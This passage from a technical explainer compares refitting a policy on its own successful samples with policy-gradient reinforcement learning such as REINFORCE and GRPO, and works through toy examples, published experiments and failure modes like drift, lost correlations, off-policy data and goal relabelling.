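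Filtered self-training is appealing partly because it is simple, especially since Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that training only on correct samples was competitive with more elaborate methods. In pipelines like Tencent's, the refit does not have to reach the best policy by itself, because other training methods also improve the policy.

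## Is refitting on successes the same as policy-gradient reinforcement learning?

Many of those other training methods follow a policy gradient. With a success-or-failure reward, they begin with the same step as the refit, although developers often describe the choice between them as one between reinforcement learning and imitation. The two approaches diverge when the learner keeps training on the same batch or also learns from its failures.

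REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method. It runs the current policy and computes the gradient of each recorded action's log-probability with respect to the policy's parameters θ. It multiplies these gradients by the run's return, averages over runs, and moves θ a small step in the resulting direction, which is on average the gradient of the expected return. It then discards the data and samples again. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) notes that the most commonly used reinforcement learning algorithms for language models are also policy-gradient methods.

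### The gradient identity

Let π_0 be the policy that produced the runs, with parameters θ_0. The imitation loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the actions in its successful runs:

ℓ(θ) = −E[Σ_t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) | success].

Russo proves that at θ = θ_0,

−∇ℓ(θ) = ∇J(π_θ) / J(π_0).

The proof has four steps.

1. The expected return is the sum of p(τ|π_θ) · R(τ) over all runs. Since ∇p = p · ∇log p, its gradient is the average of R(τ) · ∇log p(τ|π_θ) over runs of π_θ.
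2. The starting state and the dynamics do not depend on θ, so only the policy's factors contribute to ∇log p. Therefore ∇J(π_θ) = E[R(τ) · Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)], with runs drawn from π_θ.
3. R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An average over successful runs is therefore an average over all runs with weight R(τ)/J(π_0), which gives −∇ℓ(θ) = E[R(τ) · Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)] / J(π_0), with runs drawn from π_0.
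4. At θ = θ_0, the runs in steps 2 and 3 come from the same policy, so the two averages are equal.

We can check this with the courier who chooses between the road and the bridge. Let θ be the log-odds that he takes the road and p the probability, initially 0.5. His success rate is 0.2 + 0.3p, and its derivative with respect to θ is 0.3 · p(1−p) = 0.075. Of every 35 successes, 25 are by road, so the derivative of their average log-likelihood is 25/35 − 0.5 = 0.214. Dividing 0.075 by his success rate of 0.35 also gives 0.214.

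The identity also holds for a finite batch. If 35 of 100 runs succeed, REINFORCE sums the gradients from those 35 runs and divides by 100, while imitation divides the same sum by 35. The 65 failures have zero reward and contribute nothing to either sum. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) treats reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), a form of filtered self-training, as a variant of REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1.

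Dividing by the success rate changes the length of the step but not its direction. When one run in a hundred succeeds, the imitation step is 100 times as long as the policy-gradient step at the same learning rate. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale gradients by their typical size, remove most of this difference. With many prompts, the direction stays the same only if the developer pools the successes from all prompts instead of weighting prompts equally.

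### One step or many

Suppose the courier uses a learning rate of 1 and, for REINFORCE, divides each gradient by his current success rate so that both methods start with the same step. That step raises his probability of taking the road from 0.5 to 0.553. A second step raises it to 0.593 if he reuses the same record, or to 0.603 if he collects a new one first.

The gap widens with further steps. The courier who reuses the old record stops at a road probability of 0.714, the share of road trips among his original successes. The policy gradient at that point is still 0.061 in favour of the road, so a courier who samples afresh after every step continues towards 1. The first courier has completed one refit and needs a new record to improve further.

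Russo therefore describes REINFORCE as the special case of success conditioning with one gradient step per batch. With more steps, the policy moves towards a fixed target that depends only on the old policy, and the later steps no longer follow the gradient of the current policy's success rate.

This matters in practice because generating and checking runs often takes far more resources than training on them. A policy-gradient method that reuses old runs has to correct for how the policy has changed since they were collected. Refitting needs no correction, however many training steps are taken, because the old successes are the samples that define its target. But if training stops early, the learning rate and the number of steps still affect the result.

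### Is it only prediction?

One view is that training on filtered data is just supervised learning, since the model only learns to predict recorded actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, classifies fitting action labels as supervised learning even when the policy collected the data itself.

That is a fair description of a single fit, but it leaves out the filter, which depends on the reward and produces the improvement. If the courier imitated all his days instead of only the successful ones, he would find that he took the road on half of them and would keep his current policy. In general, the gradient of the log-likelihood of a policy's own unfiltered runs averages to zero at the current policy, so the expected change comes entirely from the filter. Each new policy then produces the data for the next fit, so the repeated procedure optimizes the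 reward even though every fit is ordinary prediction.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar claim about a single dataset. They show that fine-tuning on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective when the reward is sparse. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives such a bound from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u. With u as the ratio of a run's probability under the new and old policies,

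J(π) = E[u · R(τ)] ≥ E[(1 + log u) · R(τ)],

where both averages are over runs of the old policy. The only part of the right-hand side that changes with π is the reward-weighted log-likelihood, which is what the refit maximizes. The bound is slightly looser than the one from Jensen's inequality, but both have the same maximum.

The bound is useful only near the old policy. At the courier's first refit, it guarantees a success rate of at least 0.383, and the true rate is 0.414. If he took the road 95% of the time, the bound would fall to 0.280 while the true rate rose to 0.485. Maximizing the bound therefore stops him well short of the best policy.

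Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting each successful run by u, which they recompute as the policy changes. Once the courier takes the road with probability 0.714, each successful road trip in his old record gets a weight of 0.714/0.5 = 1.43, and each successful bridge trip gets 0.57. His 25 road successes and 10 bridge successes then count as 35.7 and 5.7, so the road's share is 86%, the same as he would have found by collecting a new record. With exact weights, each step again follows the policy gradient, even though the data are old.

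Exact weights are impractical for long texts. If a model makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more probable, the weight for the whole text is about 21,000. According to *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), the original method clips its weights, with settings of 0.2 and 1.8. Clipping reduces noise but makes the gradient inexact. Qin and Springenberg report results competitive with more advanced reinforcement learning algorithms, including 66.7% on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems.

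Fine-tuning resembles reinforcement learning less closely when someone else wrote the training data. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows that training on an expert's answer is equivalent to a policy gradient in which the reward is 1 only for that exact answer and the gradient is weighted by one over the answer's probability. An answer that the model would give one time in a thousand therefore gets a weight of 1,000. The paper identifies this weighting as a main reason why models trained on expert answers generalize less well. The first step of a refit avoids the problem because the model's own answers appear in the data in proportion to their probability, which cancels the weight.

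*RM-R1* (2025) also objects that a fixed set of successes may contain no example that distinguishes two policies. This can happen when the policies differ only in rare situations that are less common among successful runs than among all runs. If such situations make up one in a thousand successful samples, a set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing them all. The objection is a good reason not to rely on one filtered dataset, but it does not distinguish refitting from every policy-gradient method, because REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 also gets its gradient only from successes.

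### What failures add

Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, from each run's reward before multiplying it by the gradient of that run's log-likelihood. Failures then get a negative weight, so the update makes them less likely. The gradient of the log-likelihood averages to zero over all runs, so a fixed baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update, but it can make the update from a single batch much less noisy.

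Suppose the courier records only ten days. By chance he takes the road twice, succeeding once, and the bridge eight times, succeeding twice. If he imitates his three successes, he becomes more likely to choose the bridge. If he first subtracts the average reward of 0.3 from each day's reward, the road trips have a total weight of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the bridge trips have 2 × 0.7 − 6 × 0.3 = −0.4. He then becomes more likely to choose the road, because the six failed bridge trips now count against the bridge.

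*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this idea to language models. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. The weight on an answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers in eight are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If seven are correct, the weights are 0.38 and −2.65. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero, so GRPO in effect filters out prompts that are currently too easy or too hard. The group mean also replaces the separate value network that PPO needs.

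Negative weights are risky when the learner takes many steps on one batch. The log-probability of a failed answer has no lower limit, so the objective can keep growing as the model makes that answer less likely. GRPO limits this by clipping the objective. Once the probability of a token in a failed answer has fallen by a set fraction, often 20%, lowering it further no longer increases the objective. GRPO similarly limits increases for successful answers.

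Dropping the failures also removes the danger. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that the objective then has an upper limit, and the model can quickly learn to match the successful samples. However, the policy stays closer to the one that produced the data, so it can improve less before the developer has to sample again.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that GRPO is a form of filtered supervised learning. When GRPO is applied to language models, the state is usually just the text so far and every token in an answer shares the credit equally, so writing an answer amounts to a single choice among a vast number of possible answers. They drop GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model and assume that no token reaches the clipping limits. GRPO then reduces to a weighted fit that raises the probability of correct answers and lowers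 that of wrong ones. In their experiments on GSM8K and the arithmetic game Countdown, such a fit performed comparably to GRPO.

The resemblance is real and does not depend on the structure of text generation, since Russo's identity holds for the commuter's random traffic as well as for tokens. It does not make GRPO a kind of imitation, because GRPO also learns from wrong answers without imitating them. Samineni and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning may only refine abilities the model already has. The algebra alone cannot establish this, since supervised fits can also change a policy a great deal over many rounds.

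### Experiments that sample afresh

Researchers once expected refitting to do worse than policy-gradient methods in practice. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on training language models to act as agents, describes filtered fine-tuning as simple and fairly successful but usually weaker than standard reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning.

Xiong and colleagues tested this on maths problems from a pool of about 860,000. In each iteration, the model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems. RAFT trained only on the correct answers, while REINFORCE and GRPO also used the wrong ones. A variant called RAFT++ corrected for changes in the policy within each iteration by weighting tokens according to their new and old probabilities, with clipping. The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks, over 16 answers per problem.

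| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ and GRPO differ by less than a point on both models, so most of the improvement did not require training on failed samples. RAFT++ learned faster at first but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a rapid fall in the variety of RAFT++'s answers, which left it with fewer new solutions to learn from. Loosening the clipping limit on probability increases helped preserve variety and improved the later results.

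Training on wrong answers also did harm in some cases. This version of REINFORCE gave wrong answers a reward of −1 without subtracting a baseline, so if all four answers to a problem were wrong, it lowered the probability of all of them. Removing these problems gave REINFORCE its largest improvement, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE comes from ignoring them. One of their tests fits this explanation poorly, because subtracting the group's mean also gives these problems zero weight but did not improve the reward.

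### Experiments that reuse one batch

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested whether refitting could match GRPO given the same prompts. Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, was trained on problems that require applying several filters and transformations to a range of integers, then computing a result such as a count or a median. The three training sets were 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 mixed problems that the model had solved one to seven times in eight attempts before this training.

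For the refit, the untrained model generated 192 answers to each problem, and Chaudhry fine-tuned it on the correct ones for several passes. GRPO ran for 300 steps, each on 64 fresh answers. On the easy and mixed sets, each method used 19,200 answers. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes for the single refit on each training set, but used a published recipe for GRPO without tuning it. The table shows average accuracy over three runs on 300 new problems. The untrained model scored 67.3%.

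| Method | Easy set | Mixed set | Curated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refit | 65.9% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Three refits | not tested | not tested | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% | 77.8% |

GRPO scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher than a single refit. Its answers were longer and more often reached the length limit, which counted as a failure. If every answer that reached the limit had counted in the refit's favour, GRPO would still have led by at least six points. In single-run controls on the mixed set, GRPO scored 47.7% with random rewards and 63.7% with rewards only for stating a final answer. The gain therefore depended on checking answers for correctness.

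Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed and curated sets came from hard problems. The untrained model solved 29% of these, the refitted models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. Chaudhry kept every correct answer for refitting, which left little data on hard problems: only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept in the mixed set. Limiting the number of answers kept per problem might narrow the gap between refitting and GRPO.

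The curated set, made up of the kind of problems that give GRPO a signal, tested whether GRPO's advantage comes from choosing which problems to learn from. Training on it did not help the refit. Sampling again from the improved model helped somewhat, since three refits scored 3.2 points higher than one. That gain is uncertain, because the three refits also involved slightly more training, and re-evaluating a model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

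GRPO was still 7.7 points ahead of three refits. Learning from failures may explain part of this, but GRPO also sampled from its current policy 300 times instead of three, used a higher learning rate and, on this set, had more answers to learn from. We can't tell from this experiment how much each difference contributed.

Russo's identity helps reconcile these results with those of Xiong and colleagues. RAFT drew new answers in every iteration, so its updates stayed close to policy-gradient steps. Chaudhry's single refit took between 1,664 and 6,920 steps on answers from the untrained model, so most of its training was toward a fixed target. The number of problems also differed greatly, and a model is more likely to memorize problems when it is fitted repeatedly to only 100 of them.

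### Data and objective

In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on German maths problems and tested it in ten languages. Fine-tuning on existing solutions gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, and GRPO gave 71.5%. Fine-tuning with the same objective as before, but only on correct answers sampled from the GRPO-trained model, gave 66.8%.

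Both fine-tuned models learned by imitation, so the 20.5-point difference between them comes from the data. Part of that difference may come from the language of the solutions, since on another maths test the GRPO model never stayed in German when answering German questions. The experiment shows that a model can acquire most of GRPO's gain by imitating good samples. It does not show that refitting could have reached 66.8% by itself, because GRPO had already found the solutions.

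| Comparison | What changes | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: existing solutions to samples from the GRPO model | The data | 20.5 |
| Chaudhry: one refit to three | Fresher data and slightly more training | 3.2 |
| Chaudhry: three refits to GRPO | Failures, frequency of sampling, learning rate and number of answers | 7.7 |
| Xiong and colleagues: RAFT++ to GRPO | Failures and how the method scales rewards | 0.2 and 0.8 |

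The tests differ too much to compare the sizes of these gains directly. The last row comes closest to isolating the effect of the objective, because both methods drew new samples in every iteration. The small gains there suggest that training on failures matters less than fresh data when problems are plentiful, although average accuracy may understate the value of failures. Chaudhry cites a 2025 experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which training only on correct answers raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered the chance of finding a correct answer in many attempts. Training only against wrong answers often matched GRPO.

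## When does refitting stall or go wrong?

RAFT++ learned more slowly as its answers became less varied. Exact refits also concentrate probability on the better actions, but they never remove an action that sometimes succeeds. Refitting to a finite batch of samples breaks the proofs' assumptions and can remove such an action. Breaking other assumptions causes different failures.

### Small batches

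Suppose a player takes an action with probability 0.01 that always succeeds, while her other actions succeed half the time. An exact refit would almost double the action's probability. But a batch of 100 runs has a 0.99^100 ≈ 37% chance of not containing the action. A policy that fits such a batch exactly gives the action a probability of zero, so no later batch can contain it.

The action also has to succeed to pass the filter. If it succeeded 60% of the time, it would still be better than the others, but 55% of batches would have no successful run that included it.

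Whole states can drop out in the same way. Brun and Sun remove every state from which the first policy never succeeds, because such states offer no successes to imitate. States from which the policy rarely succeeds can also drop out, because a finite batch may contain no successes from them. If the policy succeeds from a state one time in a thousand, 100 visits to it have about a 90% chance of containing no success.

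Small batches also let chance change the policy. Suppose two levers succeed equally often, and a player who pulls each half the time keeps 100 successes per round. An exact refit would leave her policy unchanged, but a real batch might contain 56 successes from one lever and 44 from the other, and she would then pull the first lever 56% of the time. The expected split in the next round is also 56 to 44, so nothing corrects the error, and each new batch adds its own. These random changes accumulate over many rounds until she pulls only one lever, and after that her policy no longer changes.

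Population geneticists call the same process genetic drift. Their standard approximation gives an average of about 140 rounds before she is left with one lever. If the levers succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, the approximation gives a 12% chance that she ends up with the worse one. With 1,000 successes per round, that chance is negligible.

One remedy is smoothing, or mixing the fitted policy with one that tries everything. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop that mixes in the uniform policy after every fit. If the uniform policy makes up 10% of the mixture, each of two levers keeps a probability of at least 5%, so a lever that the fit has dropped can return. But the player also keeps pulling the worse lever at least 5% of the time. These random choices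 add up over long sequences. If a language model picked one token in a hundred at random, fewer than 1% of its 500-token answers would contain no random tokens.

Another remedy is to limit how far each update can move the policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Information Loss* (2011) attributes premature convergence to the information that policy updates lose, and limits this loss by bounding the KL divergence. If the divergence from the old policy to the new one can be at most 0.01, an action with a probability of 1% cannot fall below about 0.16% in one round. At that probability, it would still be missing from the next batch of 100 runs 85% of the time and could then become even less likely, so the limit only delays the action's disappearance. The limit also slows progress, since a player who pulls two levers equally often can raise the probability of pulling the better one only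 to 57% in a round.

A learner can also keep old samples. In *Variational Inference for Policy Search in changing Situations*, Neumann (2011) fits each policy to a long history of attempts. To check whether a few samples carry most of the weight, he divides the sum of the weights by the largest weight. If the result is below a threshold, set between 5 and 15 in his experiments, he repeatedly raises every weight to the power 0.9 until the result reaches the threshold.

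For example, if one sample has a weight of 1 and nine have a weight of 0.1, the sum is only 1.9 times the largest weight. The procedure has to repeat ten times to reach 5, raising the small weights to about 0.45. The fit then depends less on one possibly lucky sample, but each of the other nine now counts almost half as much as that sample rather than a tenth.

### Policies that are too simple

Refitting with exact averages can still end at a poor policy if the policy cannot represent the pattern in the successful runs. Suppose a machine has two switches. The reward is 3 if both are on, 2 if both are off, and 0 otherwise. The policy sets each switch independently and starts by turning each one on with probability 0.3.

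The average reward is then 3 × 0.3² + 2 × 0.7² = 1.25. Trials with both switches on contribute 0.27 of this, so the refitted probability that each switch is on is 0.27/1.25 = 0.216.

| Refits | Probability that each switch is on | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.216 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0.102 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 2.00 |

The average payoff rises in every round, as EM guarantees, but the loop ends with both switches off. If both probabilities had started above 0.4, it would have ended with both on and a payoff of 3.

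Refitting fails here because the fitted policy loses the correlation between the switches. In the reward-weighted record, both switches are on 21.6% of the time and both are off the rest of the time. The fitted policy also turns each switch on 21.6% of the time, but independently, so both are on in only 4.7% of trials. A policy with a separate probability for each combination would keep both on 21.6% of the time. Each further refit would then multiply the odds of both on against both off by 3/2, and both on would become the more likely combination at the fifth refit.

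Setting the second switch based on the first would also solve the problem. Language models choose each token based on the earlier ones, so they can represent such dependencies, although an imperfect fit may still miss some.

The same loss occurs when a robot's policy is a single Gaussian and two separate actions are good. Suppose a vehicle is heading for a tree with a gap on either side. Steering commands within 0.5 of −2 or 2 take it through a gap, and all others end in a crash. The policy starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and succeeds 12% of the time.

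The successful commands lie equally on both sides, so their average is 0. The refitted policy still aims at the tree, but its standard deviation widens to 1.87, which raises the success rate to 24%. With exact averages, further refits leave the success rate at about 24%. A Gaussian with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.25 would succeed 95% of the time. Sampling noise might eventually shift the policy's mean towards one gap, but until then most attempts would crash.

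Neumann avoids this averaging by reversing the KL divergence. Let q be the reward-weighted target and π the fitted policy. Maximum likelihood minimizes KL(q ‖ π), which Neumann calls the *M-projection*. This divergence is large when the policy rarely takes actions that are common in the target, so the Gaussian widens to cover both gaps. His method minimizes KL(π ‖ q), the *I-projection*, which is large when the policy takes actions that are rare in the target. A Gaussian that covers both gaps now has a large divergence because it also produces the commands in between, which hit the tree. A Gaussian that covers one gap and closely matches that half of the target has a divergence of only about log 2, or 0.69.

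The reversal also changes what the loop improves. Neumann weights an attempt of cost C by exp(−C), apart from a baseline and a scale. With these weights, minimizing KL(π ‖ q) is the same as maximizing

−E_π[C] − KL(π ‖ π_k).

The old policy π_k has zero divergence from itself, so an exact I-projection cannot raise the expected cost. An ordinary refit with the same weights can still raise it, because this refit guarantees only that the average of exp(−C) does not fall.

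The I-projection usually has no exact formula, so Neumann finds it by gradient descent, which takes more computation than weighted regression. The projection may also settle on the worse of two good actions. He did not observe this in his tests, but he reported medians over 20 trials because one or two of them usually failed to find a good solution.

In one test, a simulated cannon had to hit targets at different distances in varying wind. Several combinations of angle and speed can hit the same target, but their average may miss. The I-projection learned faster than the M-projection and reached a better policy.

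A richer policy, such as a mixture of several Gaussians, can keep both gaps by putting one Gaussian on each good action, but the learner has to explore carefully enough to find all the good actions. *Trust-Region Variational Inference with Gaussian Mixture Models* (Arenz, Zhong and Neumann, 2019) fits such a mixture and limits each update with a trust region.

### Samples from another policy

Neumann's old attempts came from earlier policies, and he left out the correction for this to keep the method simple. To see what such samples teach, let β be the policy that produced them. A refit that weights them by return gives

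β(a|s) · Q_β(s,a) / V_β(s),

where Q_β and V_β are the values under β. This is an improvement on β, but it may be worse than the current policy.

With the levers that pay 1 and 3 on average, the player pulls the better one 90% of the time after two refits and earns an average of 2.8 per pull. If she now refits to her first record, in which she pulled both equally often, she goes back to pulling the better lever 75% of the time, and her average payoff falls to 2.5. If she instead refits to equal numbers of pulls from her old and current policies, she pulls it 87.5% of the time and averages 2.75, which is still less than 2.8.

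Qin and Springenberg correct for the difference by reweighting each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under β. With these *importance weights*, a refit to the first record gives the better lever a probability of 96.4%, the same as a refit to new samples.

In longer runs, the correction has to include every action that affects the reward. In the earlier two-step example, going right leads to a choice between a good action and one that never succeeds. After one refit from random choices, the player goes right 47.4% of the time and always takes the good action there, for an expected return of 0.689.

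Suppose she refits to her first record again but corrects only for the first choice. In that record, going right succeeded only 45% of the time because half of her second choices were bad, so she becomes less likely to go right and her expected return falls to 0.679. If she instead weights each run by the product of the ratios for both choices, runs with the bad action get zero weight and those with the good action count double. Going right is then worth 0.9, and her expected return rises to 0.747, as it would with new runs.

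With exact averages, these weights fully restore the EM guarantee, provided that β has a nonzero probability of producing each successful run that the current policy can produce. This condition is needed because weighting can only adjust the influence of runs that are in the data.

With finite samples, a few runs can have most of the total weight. Suppose β generated the old runs by choosing between two actions with a fair coin at each of 100 steps, and the current policy prefers one of them 60% to 40%. Each step multiplies a run's weight by 1.2 or 0.8. The average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is 1.04^100, or about 50. As a result, 1,000 old runs estimate an average only about as precisely as 20 new ones.

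### Runs relabelled with the goals they reached

Some methods deliberately learn from attempts at other goals. In *goal-conditioned supervised learning* (GCSL), by Ghosh and colleagues, the policy π(a|s,g) takes a goal g as an input. The learner sets a goal, runs the policy and records the state it reaches. It then trains the policy to take the same actions when given that state as the goal. A darts player who aims at 20 and hits 5 would record the throw as a correct way to hit 5.

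*Upside-down reinforcement learning* (UDRL), which Schmidhuber proposed in 2019, is more general. Its commands include the number of steps allowed, and the goal can also be a total reward. Both methods treat every run as a success for whatever it achieved, so they can learn even when the policy almost never reaches the goal it was given.

The weakness is that the examples for one goal come from policies aimed at all the others. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, divide the update into two steps. The first averages the policies for the different goals in each state into a single policy β(a|s). The second reweights that average by the chance of reaching each goal:

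π_{k+1}(a|s,g) ∝ β(a|s) · Q_β(s,a,g).

The reweighting guarantees a policy at least as good as β for reaching g, but β may be much worse at this than π_k(a|s,g), the current policy conditioned on g. The loop therefore no longer performs EM on the probability of reaching a fixed goal.

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives a very small example with two goals, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. Each action reaches the goal of the same number with probability α, and the other goal otherwise. Each goal is requested equally often. The best policy is to take the action that matches the requested goal, which succeeds with probability α.

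Suppose α is 0.6 and the learner starts with this best policy, aiming for each goal in 100 of 200 runs. Of the 100 runs that end at goal 0, 60 were aimed at goal 0 and used action 0, while the other 40 were aimed at goal 1 and used action 1. After relabelling, the new policy takes action 0 only 60% of the time when the goal is 0. By symmetry, it takes action 1 only 60% of the time when the goal is 1. The success rate falls from 0.6 to 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and it stays there in every later round if the sample frequencies match their probabilities exactly.

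| α | Success rate of the best policy | Success rate after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.980 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ordinary refitting also copies lucky successes, but repeated rounds make the actions that produced them rarer. Here, action 1 never becomes rare, because it is the best way to reach goal 1. In each round, some attempts at goal 1 land on goal 0 by accident, so action 1 is added again to the examples for goal 0.

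Štrupl and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond this example. If two goals have different best actions one step from the end, but every action has some chance of reaching either goal, the loop cannot converge to the best policy for both.

This is because reweighting can multiply the odds of an action only by a limited factor, which is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 when α is 0.6. For the reweighted policy to choose the right action almost always for both goals, the average policy would have to favour two different actions almost always, which is impossible. More data or more rounds would not help.

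Ghosh and colleagues proved that GCSL maximizes a lower bound on its success at reaching goals. Success can still fall from 0.6 to 0.52 because their bound, unlike the one in EM, need not equal the true objective at the current policy.

Eysenbach and colleagues found an example where performance gets worse every round. They expect little harm when different goals take the learner through different states, since there is nothing to average. If different goals need similar actions, averaging can even help by reducing noise. The danger is greatest when different goals need different actions in the same states. In a simple navigation task, they asked for one goal nine times as often as another, and the loop learned a good route only to the more common one.

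If only one goal matters, always asking for that goal avoids the problem and makes the loop EM again. With several goals, the learner can keep only the runs that reached the goal they were given. In the two-goal example, all the kept runs for goal 0 would then use action 0, so the best policy would stay in place. Štrupl and colleagues (2025) show that this selection turns the update back into reward-weighted regression, but they also point out that it uses far fewer samples and so slows learning. This loses much of the original advantage, because an untrained learner may almost never reach the goal it was given.

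Eysenbach and colleagues instead keep the relabelled runs and undo the averaging. Alongside the goal-conditioned policy π(a|s,g), the learner fits a second policy, π_N(a|s), to the same actions without showing it the goal. The corrected policy is

π_new(a|s,g) ∝ π_k(a|s,g) · π(a|s,g) / π_N(a|s).

The ratio on the right estimates the factor by which each action changes the chance of reaching g. With α = 0.6 and goal 0, it is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for action 0 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for action 1. The correction leaves the best policy unchanged. If the policy starts with equal probabilities, the correction multiplies the odds of the correct action by 1.5 in every round, as ordinary refitting would, but it uses all the runs.

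When a run has several steps, the one remaining difference is that the ratio reflects the chance of reaching g if the learner follows the average policy afterwards, rather than the policy for g. Importance weights could correct this but would vary too much, so Eysenbach and colleagues propose reusing a run for another goal only if its probability under that goal's policy is within a fraction ε of its probability under the policy that produced it.

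With exact fits and finitely many states, actions and goals, the loop then eventually comes within 2γε/(1−γ)² of the best value. This guarantee is weak unless ε is very small. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.8, but the value in a goal-reaching task cannot exceed 1. A smaller ε tightens the guarantee but leaves fewer runs to learn from.

Eysenbach and colleagues left out this filter in their experiments and used only the ratio. The median improvement over GCSL was 3% on the benchmark tasks from the GCSL paper. It rose to 149% when they skewed the distribution of actions and to 62% when they skewed the distribution of goals. They suggest that the original tasks may be accidentally easy for GCSL because the tasks' data are close to uniform.

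Nearly deterministic dynamics may also help explain why GCSL and UDRL often work in practice. In the two-goal example, relabelling lowers the success rate by only one percentage point when α is 0.99. More generally, Štrupl and colleagues proved in 2025 that exact relabelled refits converge to the best policy when the dynamics are deterministic. They also proved that with dynamics close enough to deterministic, the success rate stays close to the best possible after any fixed number of rounds.

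Their results for the limit of infinitely many rounds are narrower and require either a unique best policy or starting commands that cover all the states that matter. Mixing the uniform policy into every fit removes this requirement, but some random actions always remain. The analysis assumes exact frequencies and a finite number of states, so it does not cover small batches or neural networks. It also includes examples, with dynamics far from deterministic, in which a tiny change in the transition probabilities causes a large change in the success rate.
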